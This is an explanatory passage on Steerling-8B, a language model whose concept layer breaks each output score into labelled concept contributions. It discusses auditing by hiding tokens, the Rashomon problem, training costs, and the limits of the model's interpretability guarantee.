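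$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part of the score that the concepts don't explain. In an invented example, the score for "salmon" might be 3.0, with 1.8 from a fish concept, 0.9 from a cooking concept and 0.3 unexplained. Removing the cooking concept at this layer would lower the score by exactly 0.9.

The model is also trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens. An auditor can therefore replace an input token with the "hidden" marker and measure the effect. This avoids a common problem with feature attribution, where the edited input may be unlike anything in the training data.

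Madsen and colleagues present the design partly as an answer to the Rashomon problem, which is that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations. Two training runs would produce models with different parameters but the same list of labelled concepts and the same way of adding up contributions. The models could still weight those concepts differently, but an auditor could read off the difference, whereas in two ordinary networks even finding corresponding parts is difficult.

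Training a model with a concept layer requires labeled data. No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers built one with more than 33,000 entries and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer made models somewhat worse at predicting text, but the difference did not grow with scale.

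On standard tests, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The models differed in both design and training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the concept layer. Other designs may have greater drawbacks. Barez and colleagues point to models that are easier to read because most of their connections are zero, but these models have to be much larger than ordinary ones to perform as well.

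The guarantee also covers less than the word "interpretable" may suggest, because it applies only to the last step, from concepts to output, and not to how the earlier layers decide which concepts are present. The model developed some of the concepts in training, and these have no human label. Even a labelled concept can contain information that its label does not mention. In an example from the paper, a concept called "sports" might also contain information about gender, so the sum would be correct but the label would mislead the reader.

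Steerling-8B can also list training texts related to an output, but it finds them by similarity. The researchers do not claim that those texts caused the output. To find out whether removing the texts from the training data would change the output, a developer would still need an influence estimate or another training run.
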